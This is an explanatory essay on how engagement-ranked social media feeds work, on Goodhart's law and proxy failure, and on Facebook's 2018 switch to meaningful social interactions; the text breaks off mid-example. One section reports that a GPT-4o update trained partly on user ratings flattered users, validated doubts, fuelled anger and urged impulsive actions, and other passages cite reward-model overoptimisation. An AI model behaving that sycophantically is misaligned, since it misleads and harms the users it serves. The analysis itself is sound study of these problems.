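# Engagement as the objective of recommendation algorithms: does it serve users' wellbeing and society?

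## How a social media feed is ranked, and the case for engagement

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform such as Facebook, Instagram, X or TikTok shows a user who opens it. The list is usually longer than anyone will scroll through, so its order determines much of what people see. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* notes that Instagram reported its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016. On most large platforms, a recommender system, software that selects and ranks content for each user, sets the order mainly by predicting engagement. Engagement means the user actions that the platform records, such as clicks, likes, comments, reshares and time spent watching. *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public explanation by Facebook's parent company, Meta, describes models that help select the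 content "you're most likely to engage with".

Engineers build such a system to maximize predicted engagement, which they call its objective. Whether this objective also serves users' wellbeing and society is a separate question, and much of the disagreement about it depends on details of how ranking works.

Ranked feeds are usually compared with a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Twitter, now X, ran something close to this until 2016, and Meta still offers one in Facebook's Feeds tab, with advertisements among the posts. A chronological feed is less neutral than the name suggests, because on most platforms it includes posts that followed accounts have reshared. A post can therefore still reach millions of people without any ranking.

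### From a thousand posts to an ordered list

Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?*, describe how Facebook ranked its main feed, then called News Feed. The process takes about a second and starts when a user opens the app. The system gathers everything the user's friends, groups and pages have posted since the last login, along with recent posts the user never scrolled down to and older ones that have since started a conversation among friends. This gives more than a thousand candidates per person. After checks for posts that may break the platform's rules or come close to breaking them, a lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500. Larger neural networks then score each remaining post, and the system sorts the posts by score. A final pass adds variety so that the user does not see several videos in a row.

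*News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018) divides feed ranking into four elements: the inventory of available posts, the signals that describe them, the predictions, and a relevancy score. X documents much the same design for its "For You" feed, except that the candidate posts come both from accounts the user follows and from accounts the user doesn't follow. On TikTok, the accounts a user follows matter much less.

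The predictions rest mostly on past behaviour. A model estimates how a user will react to a post from how similar users reacted to similar posts, and "similar" largely means having a similar record of engagement. These records are enormous. The Knight First Amendment Institute calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of over half a million videos. Even so, the models are poor at predicting what one person will do with one post. On most platforms users engage with less than 1% of what the system recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions are valuable because small improvements in the odds of engagement add up over billions of posts.

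Since people can react to a post in many ways, the system makes several predictions for each one and has to combine them. The standard method is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

and so on for every action in the formula. Take two posts competing for the top place in one user's feed. Post A is a pleasant photograph that the user may well like but will probably not discuss. Post B is an argument, less likeable and more likely to draw a comment. A like is worth 1.

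| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 30 | Score if a comment is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Post B | 3% | 2% | 0.03 + 0.60 = 0.63 | 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13 |

The argument ranks higher than the photograph when a comment has a weight of 30, but lower when the weight is 5. The order flips when a comment is worth exactly 7 likes. The user, the posts and the accuracy of the predictions are the same in both columns. Somebody at the company decided how much a comment matters, and that is a value judgement even when it is made in a technical setting.

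### What the weights look like in practice

Twitter published part of its ranking code in March 2023. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety, read the formula as making a like worth half a retweet, a reply worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answers worth 75. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reproduces his reading. Twitter had already changed the numbers in one update to the file by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* discussed the formula.

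In August 2026 X released much more of its code, including the parameters that weigh the signals. It withheld the systems that use its AI model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026), which relays a Business Insider report, gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for following the author, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, and 20 for copying the post's link. A reply's weight had fallen from 27 times that of a repost to 5 times. The comparison is rough because the two formulas cover different sets of actions, but it suggests how much one company's weights can change in three years.

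The formula multiplies each of these weights by the probability that a particular viewer will take the action. Hutchinson describes the weights as points per action, an understandable misreading, but the formula does not add up actions that other people have already taken. The difference matters most for the negative weights. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026), a marketing agency's blog post and so a source to treat with some care, gives −234 for reporting a post, −58.8 for muting its author and −43.2 for tapping "not interested". A popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes came from dividing 234 by 0.5, the weight of a like. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains why that is wrong. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.025 to the score and the possible report subtracts about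 0.023, so the two nearly balance.

Foreground Digital also describes a comment in X's code, according to which the weights reflect both how much the company values an action and how often it happens. A weight therefore doesn't measure value alone, but adjusting for frequency still involves a judgement. Multiplying by a probability already makes a rare action count for little, and increasing its weight to compensate is a decision that the action should affect the order of posts anyway.

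Even a company that uses data to set the weights must first judge what the weights are for. Suppose the goal is retention, the share of users who keep coming back over weeks or months. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop of 18 people from seven large platforms, three universities and one institute, and reports no consensus on how to find the weights that maximise retention. Experiments give trustworthy answers but have to be so large and long that a company can try only a few combinations. Records of ordinary use are plentiful but mislead, because people who comment a lot differ in other ways from people who don't. The participants instead had rules of thumb, mainly that actions which take effort or intent (a long comment, a bookmark, a repost with added text) are more strongly associated with retention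 than quick ones.

### The score, the launch test and the company's goal

The statement that a platform "maximises engagement" can refer to different levels of decision, and a company may use a different measure at each.

The ranking score is the lowest level and orders posts for one user at one moment. The next level is the metric a team uses to decide whether to launch a change, such as a higher weight on comments. The team runs a randomised experiment, called an A/B test, that assigns some users to the new ranking and others to the old one, and compares the groups after a week or two. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the change. The team might look at clicks, posts viewed or some score of content quality, and it can reject a change even if the new ranking score did what it was supposed to do. Many companies also run what Cunningham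 and colleagues call a holdback, keeping a whole batch of new features from some users for six to twelve months to catch effects too slow for a launch test. The top level is the company's own goals, such as revenue and the number of daily users.

In Facebook's public explanation of its ranking, Lada and colleagues describe the aim as long-term value for users. They say Facebook surveys people on whether a post was worth their time and uses the answers when it combines the predictions. By this account, the company optimises engagement as a measurable proxy for a goal that is harder to measure.

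A/B tests usually randomise viewers, so they miss effects that reach both groups. If a new ranking leads newspapers to write angrier headlines, for example, users in both groups see them. The ranking may also change what a user's friends post or talk about, whichever group the user is in. A company can therefore run thousands of careful tests and learn very little about such changes.

### Objectives before 2018

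Around 2010 Facebook ordered its feed with a formula called EdgeRank, which multiplied an affinity score (how much the user seemed to care about the poster) by a weight for the type of item, then lowered the result as the item aged. Engineers wrote the affinity rules and set the weights by hand, with photographs counting for more than text. Machine learning soon replaced EdgeRank. A learning system needs outcomes to predict, and users' recorded actions provided plenty of them. YouTube at first ranked videos by the likelihood of a click. Clickbait thumbnails, often sexualised, spread across the site, and in 2012 YouTube changed the objective to a combination of clicks and watch time, the time a user is likely to spend on the video. The company reported that clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. Instagram and Twitter both moved from chronological to ranked feeds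 in 2016. When Facebook changed its own weights in 2018 to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, YouTube was already a well-known example of a company that had found it was maximising the wrong kind of engagement and had apparently profited from the correction.

### The case for engagement

A platform's larger goals, such as profit or happy users, are of little help in deciding which of two posts to show first, because nobody can trace a user's satisfaction next year back to that choice. Engagement provides a signal about every post shown, including the ones a user scrolls past. It costs almost nothing to collect because it is a by-product of use, whereas a survey reaches a small fraction of users and interrupts them. The same formula can also personalize each feed, showing sourdough recipes to one person and astronomy to another without an editor deciding which interest is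 better. That is an advantage for anyone uneasy about a handful of companies deciding what is good for billions of people.

The commercial argument for engagement is that users who engage tend to return, and returning users see advertisements. Several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods, and Cunningham and colleagues report that those users spent substantially less time on the platforms and returned less often. On Twitter, they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The ranked feeds also used many other factors, such as measures of quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. But a company that switched from engagement ranking to a chronological feed should expect to lose users' time, and perhaps users, to competitors that didn't switch.

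Defenders of engagement can concede that some clicks are not signs of value and still argue that a company can choose sensible weights, lower the score of posts likely to annoy the user, as X does, check the results against retention, and correct the objective when it goes wrong, as YouTube did. Retention is better evidence of value than a click, because someone who opens the app again after a week to think about it has made something closer to a choice.

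That is a strong case that engagement ranking is good for platforms. Showing that it is also good for users and society requires four more premises, any one of which could be false even if the other three were true.

1. Engagement shows what users want. Economists distinguish revealed preference, which an observer infers from what a person does, from stated preference, which the person reports when asked. Ranking by engagement relies on the revealed kind. Even where the two agree, an action can be hard to read: a like on a picture of a singer at an awards ceremony may be for the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

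2. Getting what they want makes users better off. The test here is wellbeing, how well a person's life goes for them, which researchers usually measure by mood, life satisfaction or symptoms of poor mental health. To compare effects on such different scales they use the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. On a typical bell-shaped scale, a gain of 0.1 SD would lift someone from the exact middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

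3. What is good for users one by one is good for society. Two people may both enjoy a public quarrel whose costs fall on its target, or on readers who come away thinking that everyone on the other side is like that. Feeds also carry news to voters, and a voter's choices affect people who never open the app.

4. These links survive when a system optimises hard and the people who make content adapt to it. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection to a goal once people make it a target, is the standard reason for doubt. X's release of its weights in August 2026 gave a small demonstration of the adapting. Within days Foreground Digital was advising its readers to write posts that people would copy and send to a friend, since copying a link carried the largest positive weight, and Hutchinson was passing the same numbers on to social media managers as a guide to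 what to post.

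## Why optimising a measure can defeat its purpose

Suppose that, before a platform ranks its feed by engagement, the posts people like, share and discuss are on average better for them than the posts they ignore. For engagement to be a good basis for ranking, this must still be true after the feed is reordered and after writers and video makers notice what the platform rewards. Economists and social scientists had reasons to doubt that such a relationship would last long before social media existed.

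### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, claimed that any pattern someone has noticed in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). For example, a central bank may notice that some measure of the money supply moves in step with spending, and try to steer spending by controlling that measure. Banks and borrowers then find ways around the controls, and the measure stops tracking spending. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

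Campbell (1976), an American psychologist, independently reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a version of which he presented in 1974. He argued that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for raising it. If a platform rewards comments, for example, the number of comments becomes a poorer guide to which posts are worth reading. Campbell's law adds that the reward also damages the thing being measured, so the posts themselves get worse. Neither law predicts how large these effects will be or when they will occur, so on their own they are little use to a company deciding how to rank a feed.

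### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that people often group together as Goodhart's law. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for high scores also selects for large errors in the measure. A post can reach the top of a feed because it is good or because the model overestimated how many people would comment on it, and usually both are true of the posts at the very top. This happens with any imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses the same mechanisms, compares regressional Goodhart to choosing basketball players by height alone.

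A relationship can also hold over the range where it was observed but fail outside it, which is called extremal Goodhart. Among people who watch videos for ten minutes to an hour a day, longer viewing may well indicate greater enjoyment. A system that learns this pattern and then pushes viewing to five hours is relying on it where the extra minutes come out of sleep. The relationship may fail because it was a simplification that did no harm in the normal range, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve, or because the world behaves differently past a certain point. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional failures to interpolation and extremal ones to extrapolation, and warns that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the change in behaviour is sharp.

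Close friends comment on each other's posts a lot, but prompting people to comment may not bring them closer, because the friendship may be what causes the comments. Manheim and Garrabrant call this problem causal Goodhart. It arises when someone acts on the measure instead of using it to select among existing cases. Selecting posts that already draw comments from friends may still be a decent way to find close friendships. This distinction is relevant to Facebook's 2018 switch to prioritising meaningful social interactions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information, so a system that learns to score answers may reward length itself, and optimising for its scores may then produce answers that are longer but no better.

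Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. For example, someone who runs a page and wants traffic learns that comments raise a post's ranking, so they ask followers to comment "yes" if they love their mothers. Manheim and Garrabrant include the cobra effect in this category. It is named after a supposed episode in colonial India, when the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A platform that pays for views may likewise get videos made only for the money.

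The mechanisms often occur together. For example, the page asking for comments is an adversary, and it also produces comment counts far outside the range in which comments were a sign of a good conversation. But the mechanisms differ greatly in how much harm they can do, and simple arithmetic shows why.

### When the error is only noise

Take regressional Goodhart by itself. Let each post have a true value and a proxy score, where

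proxy = value + error

and suppose that value and error both follow a bell-shaped normal distribution with an average of zero, and that they are independent, meaning that a post's value gives no clue to its error. The best estimate of a post's value, given its score, is then a fixed fraction of the score. For normal variables that fraction is the covariance of value and proxy (how much they vary together) divided by the variance of the proxy (the square of its SD). Since the error is unrelated to value, the covariance is just the variance of value, and the variance of the proxy is the sum of the two variances. So for a post with score p,

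expected value = p × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

If value and error vary equally, the fraction is one half, and half of any high score is luck.

Suppose the system chooses the top-scoring post from 1,000, roughly the number that Facebook's ranking starts with. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.2 SD above the mean. Because the proxy includes the error, its SD is √2, or about 1.4, times that of value. The top post therefore has an average score of about 4.6, in units of the SD of value, and an expected value of half that, about 2.3. Ranking directly by value would find a post with an average value of about 3.2. Ranking by the proxy loses almost a third of the possible gain, but the user still gets a far better post than a random draw, which has an expected value of zero.

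Choosing from more posts does not reverse this. With a million posts, the expected value of the top-ranked one rises to about 3.4 SD, against 4.9 SD for a perfect ranking. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) derives a more general form of this pattern, in which the real gain and the waste grow in fixed proportion as the system chooses from more alternatives. Even a bad proxy helps. If the error had nine times the variance of value, the expected value of the top post of 1,000 would still be about 1 SD above the average. So engagement models' poor predictions of one person's reaction to one post are only a weak argument against using them.

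This result depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. Suppose that one of the 1,000 posts has an error of 20 SD that is unrelated to its value. That post will rank first, but its expected value is zero, so this one error cancels the whole benefit of ranking. In a heavy-tailed distribution, whose extremes thin out more slowly than any exponential curve, such errors keep occurring, and searching more posts turns up larger ones.

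*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. The paper is mainly about training language models on human ratings, but two of its theorems cover any process that keeps only the cases scoring above a threshold. If error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected value of the selected cases back down to the overall average. The intuition is that when two heavy-tailed quantities have a huge sum, usually only one of them is huge. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, expected value keeps rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that when error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses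 such results to sort cases into benign Goodhart, where further optimisation is useful, weak Goodhart, where it is useless, and strong Goodhart, where it is harmful.

Which of these describes a feed is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues tested two models that developers use to score a chatbot's answers, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A feed's ranking score has a ceiling, because it is a weighted sum of probabilities and no probability exceeds 1. But a ceiling gives little protection if it is high, as it may be when a company puts a large weight on a rare action.

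Whether the error is independent of value matters as much as the tails. Suppose a proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad posts and noisy only about posts within 1 SD of average, where the error has an SD of 2. The proxy is then right on average at every level of value. Yet only about one post in a billion scores above 6 because its value is that high, while roughly one in a thousand does so with a middling value and a large positive error. However high the threshold, nearly all the posts that pass it are middling. The example comes from a footnote in Kwa and colleagues' paper, and they think that independence probably fails in real systems too. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) offers a formal version that does not assume independence.

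If the error is independent of value, ranking posts by engagement cannot do worse on average than shuffling them, however heavy the error's tail. Among posts with the same error, the more valuable ones score higher and are more likely to be selected, so selection raises average value or, at worst, has no effect on it. "Strong" Goodhart here means that a platform would have done better by selecting less strictly. Ranking can leave users worse off than no ranking at all only if whatever raises engagement also lowers value.

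### When people work towards the measure

Provocation may raise engagement while harming readers. Suppose a producer, such as a small news site, has 10 units of effort to divide between substance (V) and provocation (A). Each unit of provocation draws twice as much engagement as a unit of substance, so engagement is V + 2A. Readers benefit from substance and lose from provocation, so the value to them is V − A.

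| Substance (V) | Provocation (A) | Engagement (V + 2A) | Value (V − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | −10 |

Each unit of effort that the producer moves from substance to provocation adds 1 to engagement and subtracts 2 from value. If the platform rewards engagement, the producer does best by moving all their effort to provocation. Engagement then doubles from 10 to 20, which the platform would count as a great success, even though value falls from 10 to −10.

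An analyst who checked engagement before the platform rewarded it might have found nothing wrong with it as a measure. Suppose that at that time every producer put 80% of its effort into substance out of habit, and producers differed only in how hard they worked. One with 10 units of effort would get an engagement of 12 and a value of 6, and one with 5 units would get 6 and 3. Value would be exactly half of engagement for every producer, so the two would be perfectly correlated. The correlation would break when producers started aiming at engagement, because the data came from producers who weren't aiming at it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between a proxy and a target in some reference set of cases does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy also has the highest expected target.

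The result depends on the number 2. If engagement were V + 0.9A, the metric would still be wrong, because it would rise with something that harms readers, but the producer would put everything into substance. The producer's choice depends on whether provocation or substance earns more engagement per unit of effort. A platform can influence that through its weights, and a modest change in a weight could make producers switch strategies. Real producers would switch less abruptly than this one, because they have reputations and subscribers to keep, and because the tenth provocative headline of the day probably draws less engagement than the first.

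Economists know this as the multitask problem, after a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In the model, an employee divides attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Stronger rewards for a measurable task draw attention away from the rest. For example, a teacher paid by test scores will neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that when an important task can't be measured and competes for the same attention, the best reward for the measurable task may be weak or even zero. A fixed salary can work better because people on one still tend to do a reasonable amount of everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing objectives for AI systems to writing contracts, since both involve turning a goal into something workable and losing part of it in the process. For a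 feed, Holmström and Milgrom's remedy would be to make reach depend less on engagement, rather than to look for a better formula for engagement.

The news site's case is harsher than the teacher's. A neglected task leaves something undone, whereas provocation takes value away from readers.

### Leaving things out of the objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result and illustrates it with content recommendation. In the model, a designer cares about several attributes of the world, but the system's objective includes only some of them. In the illustration, the designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and overall utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy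 to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard, so the objective contains only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose the platform begins with a chronological feed that gives 1 each for revenue and engagement quality and 7 each for diversity and wellbeing. This uses the whole budget (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100) and gives a total of 16. If the system shifts resources evenly towards revenue and engagement quality, the two things in its objective, the total rises to 20 when all four stand at 5, then falls. The objective reaches its maximum when revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which gives a total of 14.1, below the starting 16. A company that checked users' welfare only before the total peaked would have found it improving alongside the objective.

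As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can give up a little of it for more of something in the objective. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute therefore ends at its minimum. The overall harm depends on how low that minimum is. In the example, the minimum is zero, which limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is that optimising the incomplete objective will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, provided that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

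The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The designer wants more of every attribute, and more of any attribute uses up limited resources.
- Moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, which is roughly what happens when each attribute brings diminishing returns.
- The objective omits at least one attribute and never changes.
- The system pushes the objective all the way to its maximum, or raises it without limit if there is no maximum.

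The assumption of limited attention fits a feed well. The last two assumptions fit much less well, because companies revise their weights and because a system that often mispredicts what users will do is far from any maximum. The theorem describes the eventual result of optimising a fixed, incomplete objective. It can't show how close any platform is to that result, and in the worked example the early stages of optimisation were an improvement.

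*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable maximiser of a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that a sufficiently limited maximiser can improve on the present situation, a result it calls "Goldilocks' Law". A system that reorders a thousand existing posts is presumably closer to the limited kind, but it also influences what people decide to post, so it has more reach than its task suggests.

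Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid this problem. If the system can hold the omitted attributes exactly constant, every gain in a suitable objective is a real gain. Otherwise, the designer can keep revising the objective so that it always includes whatever matters most at the margin. In the example, that would mean adding diversity and wellbeing to the objective around the time all four quantities reached 5. This second method works only if the system sacrifices omitted attributes no more than it needs to and changes the world slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

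### A chatbot that learned to flatter

OpenAI ran into the problem with ChatGPT in April 2025. It trains its chatbots partly by scoring their responses on several reward signals and adjusting the model towards those that score well. For an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

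The ratings were a sensible proxy, since OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and the company believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The tests before launch did not catch the flattery. Most automated evaluations looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to approve launches measured flattery. In A/B tests, the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluations and A/B tests and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

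This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings because the update combined several changes. It does show that a proxy can go wrong without anyone gaming it, since the flattery emerged from training. It also shows another weakness of A/B tests, which can't detect a harm that users like if they measure only whether users like a change. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is also a proxy. In the later account, it also committed to blocking launches on qualitative grounds even when the A/B tests look good.

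### If every objective is a proxy

A defender of engagement can reply that the alternatives have similar problems. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most often. Survey results depend on who responds, and retention counts habit along with satisfaction. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) makes a similar point about metrics in general, and recommends combining several with qualitative accounts. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, likewise treats metrics as useful and some distortion as unavoidable.

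The reply is correct, so Goodhart's law is a reason to replace engagement with another measure only if that measure fails less badly when optimised equally hard. But some proxies are much safer to optimise than others, and the examples above suggest why.

The safest kind of proxy has only small errors across all available choices. If its score is always within e of the true value, the choice it ranks first is at most 2e worse than the best one. This is because the top-ranked choice's value is at most e below its score, its score is at least as high as the best choice's score, and the best choice's score is at most e below its value. The condition is hard to meet because the available choices include posts that producers will write once they know the rule. A proxy with larger errors is still worth optimising if those errors are independent of value and rarely extreme.

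Once producers respond to the proxy, its accuracy on past posts matters less than what it rewards. The easiest way to raise the proxy must also raise value, as it did in the example when provocation earned 0.9. For anything the objective leaves out, either the system must have little effect on it, or someone must measure it and correct the objective in time.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that a proxy must be validated under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. Click records from before a change can't show how the proxy will perform under those conditions. A two-week A/B test comes closer, but publishers have little reason to change what they write for a ranking that only a small share of their readers see. They adapt over the months after launch. A company can change a ranking weight much faster, so it has time to correct a mistake if it is measuring something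 other than the engagement it set out to raise.

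## Facebook's 2018 switch to meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook changed the goal of its News Feed product managers from helping people find relevant content to getting friends and family to interact more. The company measured those interactions with a weighted sum it called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, told CNN that Facebook had been "slightly overvaluing" the time people spent on it and undervaluing their interactions with each other.

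Much of the evidence about what followed comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. The fullest accounts are Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, in the Wall Street Journal, and Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, for CNN. The documents are mostly memos, presentations and comment threads by staff who often disagreed with one another. They are better evidence of what employees measured and worried about than of why executives made their decisions.

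### Why Facebook changed the objective

Facebook's public reason for the change was wellbeing. A month earlier, Ginsberg and Burke (2017), in *Hard Questions*, set out the research that Facebook was relying on. They distinguished passive use, such as scrolling through posts, from active use, such as messaging friends and commenting on their posts. In one experiment, researchers randomly chose some students to spend ten minutes reading Facebook and others to post or chat with friends on it. That evening, the readers' mood was worse than that of the other group. In a study that Facebook ran with Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, people who exchanged more messages, comments and posts said they felt better supported, less depressed and less lonely. The improvements were larger when the exchanges were with close friends.

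These findings support encouraging conversation between people who know each other well more than they support rewarding comments and reactions in general. Ginsberg and Burke also cite a study in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, and MSI counts likes. In an experiment they cite, stressed students felt better about themselves after scrolling through their own profiles, which involves no interaction.

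Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice. In a January 11 post quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, he said he expected time on Facebook and "some measures of engagement" to go down. He expected the drop in time to be short-term and the change to be better for the business in the long run, according to Ingram's Reuters report, *Zuckerberg changes Facebook's focus to be more 'meaningful'*.

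Mosseri (2018) explained how the change would work in a companion post the same day, *Bringing People Closer Together*. Facebook would predict which posts a user might want to interact with friends about and show those higher. It would also favour posts from friends and family over public content, so Pages, the profiles that businesses and publishers run, could lose reach, especially if people seldom reacted to or commented on their posts. Mosseri's examples of good posts were a friend seeking advice, a friend asking for travel recommendations, and a news article or video "prompting lots of discussion". He promised to keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting. But a news story can start a long argument without asking anyone to comment, and he did not distinguish such arguments from the discussion he wanted.

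Comments, likes and reshares had also fallen through 2017, a problem Facebook talked about less. Posts that staff called "original broadcast", such as a paragraph and photograph someone might share when their dog dies, had been declining for years despite the company's efforts. Employees feared that people would eventually leave. According to a data scientist's 2020 memo, the teams that studied the decline "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of the cause. An employee in an internal training video gave both motives, saying that Facebook had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

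*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a May 2018 presentation titled "Is Ranking Good?", in which a Facebook employee argued that ranking itself may discourage personal posts. A ranked feed gives people little reason to refuse a friend request, because it will hide the new friend's posts if they are dull. People then collect hundreds of friends they barely know and become less willing to post anything personal in front of them. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and the employee accepted that usage drops immediately wherever Facebook turns ranking off. If the argument is right, a new ranking formula could at best reduce the problem without removing its cause.

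Facebook's executives spoke openly about the change's commercial benefits. WGBH (2018) quotes Zuckerberg telling investors that time spent interacting with people in News Feed was already more profitable than time passively watching video. Digital Trends reported that Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, made the same point about "monetization opportunities" but denied that revenue was the reason for the change.

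The two motives are compatible as long as the interactions that keep people on Facebook are also good for them. Facebook could not tell from MSI whether they were, because the metric counted comments, reactions and reshares, which had been falling, and did not measure how people felt.

### Setting the weights in about a month

The News Feed team adopted meaningful interactions as its goal in November 2017 and needed a formula by the end of the year. Metz describes an internal note of December 21 in which staff asked how they could, in little over a month, use "rigorous research and science" to weigh a like against a comment.

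The research began with surveys of more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their own posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the person sharing and that person's friends.

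The team also drew on experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments. Analysts used the results to predict how many further original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. This is a sensible way to study the decline in personal posts, but a weight derived from it partly reflects how well a comment encourages the writer to post again, which is a poor measure of what readers get from the post.

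At launch the formula gave these points:

| Action | Points according to Metz | Points according to Hagey and Horwitz |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 | 5 for a reply to an invite, 30 for an RSVP |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | 30 |

The accounts differ only on events, perhaps because they describe different versions of the formula or different kinds of reply. Metz takes her figures from the December note, which labels them the final weights for the first half of 2018.

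A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. "You are a complete idiot" would therefore count for 30 points, while "Congratulations to you both" would probably be one word too short. Messages and reshares could also qualify by including a photograph or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the people interacting were only members of the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. These multipliers matched the surveys closely, but the weight on reshares did not. People had said they cared little about having their posts reshared, yet the formula gave the maximum to a reshare with a few words of comment.

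Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data & Society told CNN that the research looked quite limited, because the note mentions no questions about the content of posts or comments. Ethan Zuckerman of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst thought such a large change needed "thousands of different ways of testing it". A Facebook spokeswoman replied that significant internal and external research had led to MSI. She said the company had also run three tests on a subset of users before launch, with the scale at different strengths, as was its standard practice. Like other A/B tests, these could reveal little about how publishers would adapt.

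The spokeswoman also denied that MSI was a "sea change", since Facebook already used likes, comments and shares. Facebook had indeed used them before. In *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories*, Yu and Tas (2015) wrote that they had historically been some of the main factors in ranking. But Yu and Tas also announced that Facebook would start considering how long people spent on a post, because likes and comments didn't always show what mattered to them. In 2018 the company moved back towards likes, comments and shares, with much larger differences in weight between them.

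### How the points add up

Suppose only friends interact with two posts. The first announces a couple's engagement and gets 100 likes, 10 reactions and 2 significant comments. The second is about a local political dispute and gets 20 likes, 20 angry reactions and 15 significant comments.

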